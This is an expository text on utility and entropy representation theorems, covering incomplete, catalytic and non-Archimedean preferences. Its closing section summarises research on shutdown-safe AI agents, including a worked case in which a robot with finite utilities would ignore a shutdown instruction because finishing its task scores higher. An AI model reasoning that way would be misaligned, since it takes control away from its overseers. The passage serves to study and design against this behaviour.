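Enlarging the state doesn't always let a reward represent an agent's preferences. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses 0 or 1 itself, and its goal is to maximize the average total minus three times the variance. Always taking 1 scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Taking the opposite of what chance gave it makes the total exactly 1, which scores 1. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure in a case like this to temporal γ-indifference, and they propose adding the first payoff to the state.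 A reward on this larger state can make the right choices optimal. But the agent also prefers a sure 0 to an even chance of 0 or 1, although it prefers 1 to 0. This violates independence, so no reward on any set of states reproduces all of its preferences.

Limits on averages cause the same problem. Suppose an autonomous taxi should earn as much as possible while keeping its expected delay to at most 10 minutes. Plan A earns $10 with a delay of 10 minutes, plan B earns $30 with a delay of 15, and plan C earns nothing with a delay of 5. The taxi should prefer A to B, because B breaks the limit. But the preference reverses when each plan is mixed equally with C, because an even chance of B or C earns $15 on average with an expected delay of exactly 10 minutes, while an even chance of A or C earns only $5. Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to show that constrained goals can violate both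 independence and continuity. One could argue that the designer should have given delay a dollar value instead, but then the limit would no longer be the goal.

Recent work drops one axiom or another to allow for such agents. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) starts from the von Neumann and Morgenstern axioms and develops a framework for lexicographic rewards, in which a second reward matters only when the first is tied. Dropping the continuity axiom makes this possible, as Melvin Hausner showed for lotteries in the 1950s.

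*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) studies agents that receive a bonus for keeping their own actions unpredictable, a common device in reinforcement learning. The paper applies independence only to lotteries that nature settles before the agent begins to act. Applying it to the agent's own randomization would rule out the bonus, because a coin toss between two equally good plans would be exactly as good as either plan. With this restriction, the agent can value its own randomness, and the axioms still yield a reward and a discount for each action in each state.

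*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) drops the memorylessness axiom. The agent's preferences depend on a summary of the past, which is updated each period with that period's consumption and chance event. Dynamic consistency still connects preferences across periods. If two plans have the same consumption now, and the agent will find the first at least as good as the second whatever happens next, then the agent must find the first at least as good today.

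## Adding over whole systems: the parallel with entropy

The terms of a sum can also stand for whole objects placed side by side, such as stones on a pan, tanks of water or forests under one manager. One can then build a measurement scale by combining copies of the objects.

### Hölder's theorem

Otto Hölder proved the basic theorem about such quantities in 1901. Suppose we can combine any two objects x and y into x + y, every object has an opposite that cancels it, and adding the same object to both sides of a comparison never changes the result. Then a complete ordering without ties has a utility function with u(x + y) = u(x) + u(y) exactly when the ordering is Archimedean. An ordering is Archimedean if enough copies of any object better than nothing are better than any other given object.

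To weigh a stone, for example, an observer compares copies of it with copies of a standard weight. If ten copies of the stone outweigh 23 standard weights but not 24, it weighs between 2.3 and 2.4 units. Using more copies narrows the range.

But stones have no opposites, since no stone has a negative weight. Candeal, de Miguel and colleagues (2004) explain in *Representations of ordered semigroups and the Physical concept of Entropy* that without opposites the Archimedean condition is too weak to guarantee an additive utility. Suppose the agent that ranks hospital plans by lives saved, and uses money only to break ties, faces plans that each save at least one life and some money. Enough copies of any plan save more lives than any other plan, so the ordering is Archimedean. The agent prefers saving one life and $2 to saving one life and $1. Yet n + 1 copies of the worse plan are better than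 n copies of the better one, however large n is, because they save one more life. The difference between the two plans is therefore infinitely small compared with the plans themselves. If the better plan had a higher additive utility, n copies of it would have more utility than n + 1 copies of the worse plan for large enough n, so no additive utility can represent this ordering.

Candeal and colleagues therefore use a stronger condition, which they call super-Archimedean. Whenever y is better than x, there must be some n for which n copies of y are better than n + 1 copies of x. For objects that are all better than nothing, an additive utility exists exactly when this condition holds. The condition holds automatically if the objects form a connected range and combining them is continuous.

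The resulting utility u is unique up to a positive factor. Its zero point is fixed here, because adding a constant c to every object's utility would raise u(x + y) by c but u(x) + u(y) by 2c.

### The second law as a representation theorem

Thermodynamics has a similar theorem. In *The Physics and Mathematics of the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Lieb and Yngvason (1999) consider quantities of matter in equilibrium, such as a litre of water at a certain temperature. State X "can become" state Y if some device can bring about the change and then return to its initial state, leaving the surroundings unchanged except that a weight has risen or fallen. The process may be violent, such as an explosion in a closed container. A falling weight can drive a paddle that warms the water, but no such device can cool the water again, because the heat would have to end up somewhere else.

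Write (X, Y) for two systems side by side, and tX for t times as much matter in the same condition. Lieb and Yngvason assume six axioms:

- Reflexivity: X can become X.
- Transitivity: if X can become Y, and Y can become Z, then X can become Z.
- Consistency: if X can become X′, and Y can become Y′, then (X, Y) can become (X′, Y′).
- Scaling: if X can become Y, then tX can become tY for every positive t.
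- Splitting and recombination: for any t between 0 and 1, X can become (tX, (1 − t)X), and these two parts can become X again.
- Stability: if (X, εZ₀) can become (Y, εZ₁) for arbitrarily small amounts ε, then X can become Y. A grain of dust can't make the difference.

They also need the comparison hypothesis, which requires that of any two states of the same system, at least one can become the other. It must also hold for compound systems, including those made of fractional amounts, such as 0.3 litres of water at one temperature next to 0.7 litres at another.

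The axioms and the comparison hypothesis hold exactly when there is a function S, the entropy, such that (t₁X₁, t₂X₂, …) can become (t′₁X′₁, t′₂X′₂, …) if and only if

t₁S(X₁) + t₂S(X₂) + … ≤ t′₁S(X′₁) + t′₂S(X′₂) + …

whenever the total amounts on the two sides are equal. So entropy adds up over the parts of a system and is proportional to their size. It is unique up to scale and origin. The origin is free here, unlike in Hölder's theorem, because the relation only compares equal amounts.

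Marsland, Brown and Valente (2014), in *Ambiguities in order-theoretic formulations of thermodynamics*, describe this theorem as effectively a representation theorem for a preorder. They add that −S represents the relation equally well with the inequality reversed, so the theorem does not make high entropy good or bad. To compare entropy with utility, one can read "X can become Y" as "X is at most as good as Y".

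*Utility and entropy* (2001), by De Miguel, Mehta and colleagues, calls the similarity between the two representation problems "astonishing". In a later paper, Candeal and colleagues trace it to J. L. B. Cooper, who in 1967 defined an entropy function just as economists define a utility function. Cooper thought that a continuous ordering of the states always has a continuous entropy function if countably many states come arbitrarily close to all the others. A lexicographic ordering is a counterexample, much like Debreu's, and Candeal and colleagues repair the claim by also assuming that the state space is connected.

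### A mixture of good and bad

Since shared terms cancel in a sum, the relation must satisfy the cancellation law: if (X, Z) can become (Y, Z), then X can become Y. Lieb and Yngvason derive this law from their axioms. Suppose a kilogram of X can become a kilogram of Y with the help of a kilogram of Z, which comes back unchanged. By scaling, a gram of Z is enough to convert a gram of X. The same gram of Z can then convert the rest of X, one gram at a time. The argument works for any smaller amount of Z, so by the stability axiom X can become Y without any Z.

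To measure entropy, they choose two reference states, a low one X₀ and a high one X₁, such that X₀ can become X₁ but not the reverse. The entropy of X is the largest fraction λ for which

((1 − λ)X₀, λX₁) can become X.

Suppose the references are water at 15°C and water at 65°C, and ignore small changes in the water's volume and heat capacity. A heat engine can run between half a litre of each until their temperatures are equal, raising a weight and leaving a litre at 39°C. Running the engine backwards lowers the weight and restores the two half-litres. If more than half the water were hot, it couldn't become a litre at 39°C. Water at 39°C therefore has entropy ½. Pouring the two half-litres together instead gives a litre at 40°C, with an entropy of about 0.52, and no device can reverse this step.

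The proof that this definition works begins by showing that a larger share of hot water always means a higher position in the order. If a mixture with more hot water could become one with less, the shared amounts would cancel and the remaining hot water could become cold. Now take the largest λ for which the mixture can become X, which exists by stability. With any more hot water, the mixture can't become X, so by the comparison hypothesis X can become the mixture. By stability, this is still true at λ itself, so X and the mixture can each become the other. One can therefore replace every part of a compound system with an equivalent mixture of the two references, and then compare compound systems by how much hot water they contain in total. (If X is hotter than 65°C, one instead measures the 65°C water as a mixture of X and the cold reference.)

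These are the same steps as in the calibration of lotteries, where the utility of the suburban flat was a probability of getting the central one. The share of the total amount replaces probability, and the requirement that both sides have the same total amount corresponds to the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. Splitting and recombination replaces the rule that a lottery between p and p is p, and stability replaces continuity. Consistency, scaling and cancellation together replace independence, since they imply that X can become Y exactly when (tX, (1 − t)Z) can become (tY, (1 − t)Z). In a shorter account, *The Mathematical Structure of the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Lieb and Yngvason note that I. N. Herstein and John Milnor proved a very similar theorem in 1953 for "mixture sets", an abstract version of lotteries.

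But a lottery gives the agent only one of its outcomes, whereas a compound system contains all of its parts, and those parts may interact. The coin-toss defence of independence therefore doesn't apply to compound systems.

In thermodynamics, entropy is additive even though the parts interact. A litre of water at 65°C can't become a litre at 39°C by itself. It can if it is next to a litre at 15°C, because both can end up at 39°C and the total entropy is 1 before and after. The sum determines exactly which joint changes are possible, however the two litres interact. Lieb and Yngvason remark that if additivity failed, engineers would have to rewrite the steam tables for every new steam engine.

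The entropies of different materials also need a common unit. Lieb and Yngvason use a standard system with a low state Z₀ and a high state Z₁, and choose a reference state R for each material. The entropy of X is then the amount λ for which (X, λZ₀) and (R, λZ₁) can each become the other. This leaves one scale factor shared by all materials, as in the theorems about attributes, and a separate constant for each material. The constants are independent only if no process turns one material into another. Lieb and Yngvason expect 92 independent constants in nature, one for each element, or only two if nuclear processes are included.

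### What the axioms would ask of an agent

Lieb and Yngvason apply their axioms only to matter, though they suggest that an ingenious reader might use the same logical structure in another field. Applying it to an agent that ranks the states of several systems goes beyond their work. Their proof doesn't depend on the physical meaning of the relation, so an agent whose preferences satisfied the axioms would have an additive utility. However, the physical reasons for accepting the axioms don't carry over. "Can become" is transitive because one process can follow another, and consistent because two processes can run side by side without interfering, but an agent's preferences needn't have either property.

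Consistency fails if the systems complement each other. Suppose a manager prefers a pine forest to an oak forest of the same size but also likes variety. If she already has a pine forest, she would rather add an oak forest than a second pine forest. Consistency would require her to add pine, since she prefers pine to oak and the first forest is the same either way.

Scaling requires her ranking of two kinds of forest to be the same at every size. She might prefer a forest with wolves to one with deer if each covers 10,000 hectares, but a forest of one hectare can't support wolves. Splitting and recombination requires a large forest to be exactly as good as two separate halves in the same condition, and that requirement also fails if wolves need the whole range.

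Lieb and Yngvason's treatment of entropy has similar limits. They exclude single molecules, which are too small to have equilibrium states of the right kind, and stars, because two suns can't combine into a larger sun with the same properties. An agent that cares about people or works of art runs into such limits more often. For example, half a violin isn't half as good as a whole one.

One can still measure an indivisible system against a divisible one. Suppose the agent owns a house and some land. Repairing the house is worth as much as making three barren hectares fertile if the run-down house with three fertile hectares and the repaired house with three barren ones are equally good. This applies the formula for the common unit, with barren and fertile land as the standard. Korbel (2026), in *Foundations of entropy in complex systems*, reports that physicists use a divisible system in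 this way, as an "entropy meter", for systems that don't scale in the ordinary way. Lieb and Yngvason say the resulting entropy would be additive but not proportional to size, and that to prove this they would have to assume the comparison hypothesis for all systems.

If an agent ranks only pairs of whole systems, with no way to scale them, its utility may not be unique. Lieb and Yngvason give an example with three states whose values are 0, 1 and 3. Changing the 3 to a 4 doesn't affect any comparison between pairs. Comparing triples would distinguish the two scales, because three copies of the middle state tie with one copy of the highest and two of the lowest only if the highest value is 3. If the values fill a whole interval, comparisons between pairs are enough.

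Some agents violate only the stability axiom. One example is a collector who judges a wine cellar by its finest wine, however little of it there is. His ranking is complete, transitive and consistent, and scaling both cellars or dividing a wine into two parts doesn't change it. But if two cellars each contain a drop of the best wine in the world, they tie regardless of what else is in them. Without the drop, he might strictly prefer one of them. No additive utility can represent his preferences, because the drop would add the same value to both cellars and so couldn't change which one he prefers.

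### Exchanges that need a third item

Chemists call a substance a catalyst if it makes a reaction possible or faster and is still there at the end. In *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids*, Fritz (2015) uses the word for any item z such that x + z can become y + z, although x alone can't become y. The cancellation law rules out catalysts in this sense.

An ordered commutative monoid is a set of things that one can combine in any order and grouping. It includes "nothing", and adding the same thing to both sides of a comparison preserves the comparison. Fritz notes that this structure corresponds to the first three of Lieb and Yngvason's axioms: reflexivity, transitivity and consistency. He mainly has in mind resources such as chemicals or communication channels, but mentions that one can also read the order as an agent's preferences. Since he doesn't assume scaling or stability,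 the cancellation law can fail.

It does fail in quantum physics, in a case Uffink (2009) discusses in a talk, *Entropy, entanglement and utility*. Two distant laboratories share entangled particles. Each may operate on its own particles and telephone the other. A list of numbers that add up to 1 describes how entangled the particles are, with more even lists meaning more entanglement. Michael Nielsen proved that the laboratories can convert one list into another exactly when, for every k, the k largest numbers in the first list add up to no more than the k largest in the second.

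For example, they can't convert (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) into (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0), because the two largest numbers add up to 0.8 in the first list and only 0.75 in the second. Now suppose they also share a second pair of particles with the list (0.6, 0.4). To describe everything they share, one multiplies each number in one list by each number in the other. The totals of the one, two, three and four largest products are then

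0.24, 0.48, 0.64, 0.80 before the conversion

0.30, 0.50, 0.65, 0.80 after it

The remaining totals also satisfy Nielsen's condition, so the conversion becomes possible, and the laboratories still have the second pair unchanged at the end. Uffink credits Daniel Jonathan and Martin Plenio with discovering this in 1999.

The proof of the cancellation law fails here because the laboratories can't use a thousandth of a pair of particles. They can make several copies of a state, but Uffink points out that the scaling axiom still fails in one direction, because two copies of one state may be convertible into two copies of another even when a single copy can't be converted into a single copy.

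The closest everyday case is someone who prefers a book to a bottle of wine unless she also has a corkscrew. Her preferences violate both consistency and cancellation. If an agent ranks every pair and satisfies consistency, a third item can't reverse a strict preference and can only turn it into a tie, as the drop of wine does for the collector. Quantum catalysis also requires unranked pairs. In the example, neither list can be converted into the other without a catalyst, and with one the conversion works in only one direction.

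An additive function can't show whether an exchange needs a catalyst, because the catalyst's value is the same before and after. It can't show whether an exchange is possible only for many copies at once, because multiplying both sides by the same number doesn't change which is larger. It also can't show whether the exchange uses up some arbitrarily small extra amount, which Fritz calls a seed. He derives additive functions by allowing all three kinds of help, and he acknowledges that this discards information about which exchanges were possible without it. For an agent with catalytic preferences, there are likewise additive functions that respect its preferences, but these count some exchanges as acceptable that the agent would refuse.

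### Whether any two states are comparable

Lieb and Yngvason consider the six axioms highly plausible but don't think the comparison hypothesis is obvious. Cold hydrogen and oxygen can become hot water, and so can ice, but it isn't clear that the cold gases can become ice, or that ice can become the cold gases, unless some process can split the ice into its elements. Earlier writers, including Robin Giles in 1964, took the hypothesis as an axiom. Lieb and Yngvason instead derive it, for processes without mixing or chemical reactions, from further axioms about pressure and heat exchange between two bodies.

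For an agent, the comparison hypothesis amounts to completeness among combinations of equal size. The physical derivation gives no reason to expect this, because two things that an agent values may have nothing like thermal contact to put them on a common scale. The hypothesis also fails for entanglement. Uffink reports that if one counts every conversion that some catalyst makes possible, the relation satisfies all six axioms but still leaves some lists with more than two numbers unranked.

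Lieb and Yngvason call the comparison hypothesis crucial for the existence of entropy. Uffink replies that it is crucial only for entropy's uniqueness, since a theorem from utility theory shows that a family of additive functions exists without it.

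## Preferences that leave some options unranked

The theorem from utility theory that Uffink relied on arose from a long-standing doubt about completeness. Von Neumann and Morgenstern made completeness an axiom but thought it "very dubious" whether the idealization was appropriate. In 1962 Robert Aumann wrote that none of the axioms of expected utility describes people accurately, but that completeness alone was "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas recount in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021).

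### What a single utility leaves out

Aumann kept a single utility function but weakened the conditions on it. If the agent strictly prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery must have the higher expected utility. If the agent is indifferent between them, their expected utilities must be equal. If the agent leaves them unranked, either may have the higher expected utility, or the two may be equal.

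In the egg and wedding album example, let A be the egg with the extra dollar, A− the plain egg and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− and has a gap between B and each of them. A single utility function can't represent these gaps, even if we treat equal numbers as gaps, because B would need the same number as both A and A−, which must have different numbers.

Two utilities can express these preferences:

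| | A | A− | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First utility | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Second utility | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The agent regards one option as at least as good as another exactly when it scores at least as high on both utilities. A scores higher than A− on both, so the agent prefers A. B scores lower than A and A− on the first utility but higher on the second, so the agent doesn't rank B against either of them.

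Adding the two rows with any positive weights gives a utility of Aumann's kind. With equal weights, the totals for A, A− and B are 4, 2 and 3, so B ranks between A and A−. Doubling the first row gives 7, 4 and 3, which puts B last, while doubling the second gives 5, 2 and 6, which puts B first. All three functions rank A above A−, but B's position depends on the weights.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, therefore represent the agent by a set of utilities. A later draft of the paper, signed Manolo (2002), compares this set with a single Aumann utility as a guide to choice. Maximizing an Aumann utility leads to an option that the agent doesn't consider worse than any other available one, but the full set of utilities identifies all such options.

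Some options cannot have the highest total under any weights, even though the agent prefers no other available option to them. Suppose a fourth option, C, scores 1 on the first utility and 2 on the second. The agent has gaps between C and A and between C and B. C has a higher total than A only if the second weight is more than twice the first, and a higher total than B only if the first weight is larger than the second, so no weights put C above both. If lotteries are available, though, the agent has a reason to reject C. A lottery that gives A with probability ⅓ and B with probability ⅔ has expected scores of 1 and 2⅓, so the agent prefers it to C.

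### Preferred directions

Any reflexive and transitive preferences over sure options can be represented by a set of utilities. For each option z, define a utility that is 1 for every option at least as good as z and 0 for the rest. If A is at least as good as B, then by transitivity A scores at least as high as B on every one of these utilities. If A is not at least as good as B, the utility defined by B gives A a 0 and, by reflexivity, gives B a 1.

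The multi-utility theorem concerns representing preferences over lotteries by the expected values of a set of utility functions. If there are finitely many outcomes, a preorder on lotteries has such a representation if and only if it satisfies independence and continuity. These are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms without completeness. In 1998, Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells proved a result that covers this case.

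The proof is geometric. A move from lottery q to lottery p raises the probabilities of some outcomes and lowers those of others, and these changes add up to 0. The list of changes is called the direction of the move. Independence implies that the agent's preference depends only on this direction. Suppose the move from q′ to p′ has the same direction as the move from q to p. Then an even mixture of p and q′ is the same lottery as an even mixture of p′ and q. If p is at least as good as q, then by independence the mixture of p and q′ is at least as good as an even mixture of q and q′. The mixture of p′ and q is therefore also at least as good as the mixture of q and q′. Independence also permits removing the shared q, so p′ is at least as good as q′.

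By similar reasoning, stretching or shrinking a preferred direction gives another preferred direction, and by transitivity so does adding two of them. The preferred directions therefore form a convex cone. Continuity makes the cone closed, meaning it includes its boundary.

If a direction lies outside a closed convex cone, some hyperplane through the origin has the cone on one side and that direction strictly on the other. The hyperplane's equation has a coefficient for each outcome, which serves as that outcome's utility. Multiplying each change in probability by the corresponding utility and adding the results gives the change in expected utility. This change is never negative for a preferred direction, but it is negative for the excluded one. Taking one such utility function for each excluded direction gives the required set.

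With only A, A− and B, the directions lie in a plane and the cone is a wedge. Its two edges correspond to these comparisons:

- A ⅔ chance of A and a ⅓ chance of B is at least as good as A− for certain.
- A for certain is at least as good as a ⅔ chance of A− and a ⅓ chance of B.

The two sides of the first comparison have the same first utility, 2, and the two sides of the second have the same second utility, 1. Every other ranking of lotteries over the three options follows from these two comparisons. For example, the first ranks two units of A and one of B at least as high as three units of A−. The second ranks three units of A at least as high as two units of A− and one of B. If we add the two comparisons and cancel the unit of B on each side, five units of A rank at least as high as five of A−, so A is at least as good as A−. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, calls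 such a collection of comparisons a basis.

The first comparison also shows that an agent that can't rank two outcomes may still rank one of them against a lottery that includes the other. The agent can't rank B against A−, yet it would give up A− for a lottery with a ⅓ chance of B. The wedge widens as an agent ranks more lotteries. If the agent ranks all of them and isn't indifferent between them all, the wedge is half of the plane and one utility function is enough.

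### How far the preferences determine the set

The two rows of the table are one of many sets of utilities that represent this agent's preferences. Multiplying the first row alone by ten, or adding a constant to either row, gives another. So does including the sum of the rows (4, 2 and 3) as a third utility, because a lottery that does at least as well as another on both rows also does at least as well on their sum.

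Dubra and colleagues show that two sets of utilities represent the same ordering exactly when they generate the same closed convex cone, once all the constant functions are added to each. The preferences therefore determine this cone, which is also the largest set of utilities that represents them. For a complete ordering with at least one strict preference, the cone consists of one utility rescaled and shifted in every permitted way, which is the usual uniqueness up to scale and origin.

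The sizes of differences can't be compared across utilities. B scores 3 higher than A− on the second row and 2 lower on the first, but this doesn't show that the agent leans towards B. Multiplying the first row by ten would change the difference of 2 to 20 without changing any preference.

Cones of utilities also appeared on finite sets, where many different assignments of values fitted the same ranking of bundles. Any one utility in such a cone reproduced all the agent's comparisons. When the agent leaves some options unranked, the utilities in the cone disagree about some comparisons, and we need enough of them to identify the pairs the agent doesn't compare.

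A set can contain utilities that are not of Aumann's kind. In the second comparison above, A is strictly better than the lottery, but they tie on the second utility. Replacing the two rows with all their positively weighted sums avoids this. Gorno (2017), in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem*, proves that under the assumptions of Dubra and colleagues one can always choose the set so that every utility in it rises with every strict preference.

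### When there are infinitely many outcomes

With infinitely many outcomes, the theorem depends on which version of continuity one assumes. Dubra and colleagues let the outcomes form a compact metric space, such as all sums of money from 0 to 1. Under their continuity axiom, if two sequences of lotteries converge and every lottery in the first is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then the limit of the first must be at least as good as the limit of the second.

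Shapley and Baucells assumed continuity only along mixtures of fixed lotteries, but needed a further condition called properness, which requires the cone of preferred directions to have an interior. One objection, in the 2002 draft, is that it is hard to see what sort of axiom about preferences would support properness. McCarthy and colleagues supply such an axiom by showing that properness holds exactly when there is some improvement such that every other improvement is at most finitely many times as large. They also show that the theorem holds under a weaker condition, which requires only a countable list of improvements such that every improvement is at most finitely many times as large as one on the list.

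Continuity along mixtures suffices if the space of lotteries has countable dimension, but it can fail in any space of uncountable dimension. McCarthy and colleagues base their counterexample on a 1953 construction by Victor Klee. One can think of it as an agent that accepts or refuses bundles of ordinary goods and a special item z. The agent refuses z alone but accepts z together with 1/n² of a unit of each of n different ordinary goods, no matter how large n is or which goods are chosen.

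If the ordinary goods form a countable list, a utility can account for the refusal. One such utility assigns the goods the values 1, 3, 5 and so on, and assigns z the value −1. One unit of each of n different goods is then worth at least 1 + 3 + … + (2n − 1) = n², so 1/n² of a unit of each is worth at least 1, which is enough to offset z.

If there are uncountably many goods, no such values exist. Under any assignment of values, infinitely many of the goods must be worth less than some number M. A bundle with 1/n² of a unit of each of n such goods is worth at most M/n. The agent accepts z together with this bundle, so z must be worth at least −M/n. This holds for arbitrarily large n, so z can't have a negative value. So z alone is acceptable under every utility that respects the agent's preferences, although the agent refuses it.

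An agent that can describe each outcome in a finite text has only countably many outcomes. If each of its lotteries also has finitely many prizes, this problem can't arise. For the prize spaces of Dubra and colleagues, however, the counterexample shows that continuity along mixtures can replace their stronger axiom only if the space contains finitely many prizes.

### A family of entropies

Shares of matter obey the same mixing rules as probabilities, so Uffink could apply Shapley and Baucells's theorem to the Lieb–Yngvason axioms without the comparison hypothesis. The result is a family of functions rather than a single entropy, each additive over the parts of a system and proportional to their size. One state can become another exactly when no function in the family decreases. If the system has uncountably many states, the result also requires properness or the weaker condition of McCarthy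 and colleagues.

For entangled particles, the functions are known explicitly. Klimesh (2007), in *Inequalities that Collectively Completely Characterize the Catalytic Majorization Relation*, gives one for every real number r. Apart from two special values of r, it is

ln(x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + x_dʳ)

for a list x₁, …, x_d, with a minus sign in front if r is between 0 and 1. At r = 1 the function is the negative of Shannon's entropy, and at r = 0 it is minus the sum of the logarithms of the entries. If two lists differ and don't both contain zeros, the first can become the second with the help of some catalyst exactly when every function gives the second a strictly higher value. (For r ≤ 0, a list with a zero in it counts as infinitely high.) Turgut (2007), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Trumping Relation*, proves an equivalent result in terms of averages of powers.

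The functions are additive because the list for a combined system consists of products, so the sum of its rth powers is the product of the two separate sums, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. (At r = 0 this works after dividing by the number of entries.)

In the earlier example of catalysis, the sum of squares rises from 0.34 for (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) to 0.375 for (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0), as the theorem requires. For (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5, 0), the squares add up to 0.44 and 0.5, but the fourth powers add up to 0.1328 and 0.125. Since the two sums rank the lists in opposite orders, no catalyst can turn either list into the other.

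Turgut also concludes that if k copies of one list can become k copies of another, then one copy of the first can become one copy of the second with a suitable catalyst, because each inequality for k copies is k times the inequality for one copy. These inequalities are strict, whereas in the multi-utility theorem an option can tie with another on one utility and still be at least as good.

### Incomplete tastes and incomplete beliefs

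The agent with the egg and the album knew the chances but was undecided between the outcomes. An agent may instead know what it wants but have only a rough idea of what will happen. Suppose it prefers a bet on rain to a 20 percent chance of the same prize, and prefers a 70 percent chance to the bet, but does not rank the bet against chances between 30 and 60 percent. A single utility function with a set of probabilities can represent these preferences. An observer can tell the two cases apart if both lotteries with known chances and bets on events are available, because an agent with complete tastes ranks all the lotteries, while an agent with complete beliefs finds a bet on any event exactly as good as some known chance of the same prize.

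The separation argument works in either case because the set of utilities, or the set of probabilities, is convex. It is harder to apply when tastes and beliefs are both incomplete. Suppose an agent is undecided between two views about the weather and a theatre ticket. Utilities run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. Rain has probability 0.8 and the ticket has utility 0.2 on the first view, while rain has probability 0.2 and the ticket has utility 0.8 on the second.

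The agent prefers an act only if it has higher expected utility on both views, in which case its average expected utility is also higher. But the average is not the expected utility of any similar view. The ticket contributes 0.16 in the rain on both views, and 0.04 on one view and 0.64 on the other in dry weather, so its average contribution is 0.16 in the rain and 0.34 in dry weather. Since the average probability of rain is 0.5, the ticket would need a utility of 0.32 in the rain and 0.68 in dry weather.

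Nau uses Anscombe and Aumann's acts, which give a lottery in each state, and assumes finitely many states and outcomes, including a best and a worst outcome. He shows that preferences that satisfy independence and continuity, but need not be complete, can be represented by a closed convex set of functions v(s, c), each giving the value of outcome c in state s. An act is at least as good as another exactly when its expected value, summed over the states, is at least as high for every v in the set.

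Anscombe and Aumann's state-independence axiom then ensures only that at least one v in the set is a probability times a utility that is the same in every state. The axiom extends a preference in one state to the others, so it adds nothing where the agent leaves options unranked. The agent with the theatre ticket satisfies the axiom because it values the ticket at somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8 in both kinds of weather. Nau needs a stronger axiom to represent preferences by probability–utility pairs alone, and the set of these pairs is generally not convex. Duarte (2026), in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation*, faces the same problem in a quantum version of the theory and imposes state-independence on each utility separately.

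Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, propose to work directly with a convex cone of gambles. In the theory of imprecise probability, a person states which gambles she would accept, and the cone consists of the gambles she must then accept to be consistent. They prove that this theory is equivalent to the theory of incomplete preferences if there is a worst act. The cone can contain more information than the probabilities and utilities derived from it. They also find that the usual Archimedean axiom rules out the preferences of someone who knows nothing at all, and replace it with a weaker one.

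### Sums over attributes

Nau's theorem is already a result about additive utility without completeness, since each v gives a sum with one term per state. It relies on known chances within each state, which also allow a simple result for attributes such as the size and location of a flat. Suppose the agent satisfies the axioms of the multi-utility theorem and Fishburn's value independence, which requires indifference between lotteries that give the same chances for each attribute separately. If the agent is indifferent between two lotteries, every utility in the set gives them the same expected value. Fishburn's argument therefore applies to each utility and shows that it is a sum over attributes. The agent then leaves options unranked only because the utilities differ on how much the attributes are worth.

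In the setting without lotteries, the construction behind Debreu's theorem no longer works if preferences are incomplete. A standard sequence needs exact ties, and the proof that those ties exist assumes completeness. When an agent can't rank some pairs of flats, enlarging one flat can take it from worse than another, to unranked against it, to better, without the two ever being tied.

On a finite set of options, one can instead use the cone argument, with attributes gained and lost replacing changes in probability. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal 2025) treats each preference as a step from one option to another and adds these steps together, generalizing earlier work by Marcus Pivato. Finitely many steps generate a closed cone, so no continuity axiom is needed. If every option is a list of attributes, a set of additive utilities represents the agent's preferences exactly when the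 agent accepts every comparison that follows from adding up its other comparisons.

This is more demanding than independence. Suppose an agent prefers larger flats and more central ones, and that

- one room in the suburbs is at least as good as two rooms in a remote area, and
- two rooms in the centre are at least as good as three rooms in the suburbs.

Adding these comparisons and cancelling what appears on both sides implies that one room in the centre is at least as good as three rooms in a remote area. Transitivity and independence don't require the agent to accept this, so it might leave the two options unranked. If it does, no set of additive utilities can represent its preferences. An incomplete agent can therefore violate the cancellation conditions by leaving options unranked, while a complete agent can violate them only by preferring the wrong option.

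### Priorities that no amount can outweigh

An agent that puts lives before money also uses two utilities, but it uses the second only to break ties in the first. Its ordering can be complete, and its preferred directions form a convex cone, but the cone isn't closed. The agent prefers to lose a million dollars if doing so increases the expected number of lives saved, however slightly, but it doesn't prefer to lose the money for no gain. No set of real-valued utilities can represent this ordering, because any utility that is non-negative for every change that trades the money for a gain in lives is also non-negative for losing the money alone. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean.

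Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that safe AI agents must be able to handle both incomplete and non-Archimedean preferences. They model a robot whose only objective is to satisfy a human's preferences, which it has to learn from her. The robot can act, do nothing or defer to her. They prove that if the human is rational, the robot always remains under her supervision. If she is only boundedly rational, it must at least keep track of its uncertainty about her utility.

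The case for incomplete preferences starts from how developers collect data, since people asked to choose between two answers from a language model usually have to pick one, even if they can't compare them. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a person will look boundedly rational to the robot, because she may choose at random and reverse herself the next time. Someone with the preferences in the table might pick B half the time against A and half the time against A−, while always picking A over A−. In the usual models of noisy choice, the first two results would mean that all three options have the same utility, which contradicts the third. This is a good reason to let people report that they can't compare two options. The robot's own preferences are incomplete only if we assume, as the argument does, that it has no objective besides her preferences.

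Benavoli and colleagues' second argument concerns an agent that should shut down on request, without trying to cause or prevent the request, and otherwise do its job well. They assume that the human's preferences about the task and about the shutdown instruction are independent, and take her utility to be the sum of a term for each. Independence between two groups of attributes doesn't generally guarantee a sum, so additivity is partly an assumption here. They argue that under this model no agent can be both useful and reliably willing to shut down, unless the value of shutting down depends on whether the human has asked for it.

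Even then, a finite value might not be enough. If ignoring a shutdown instruction lowers utility by 100 and finishing the task raises it by 150, the robot should ignore the instruction. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give the instruction lexical priority, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh it.

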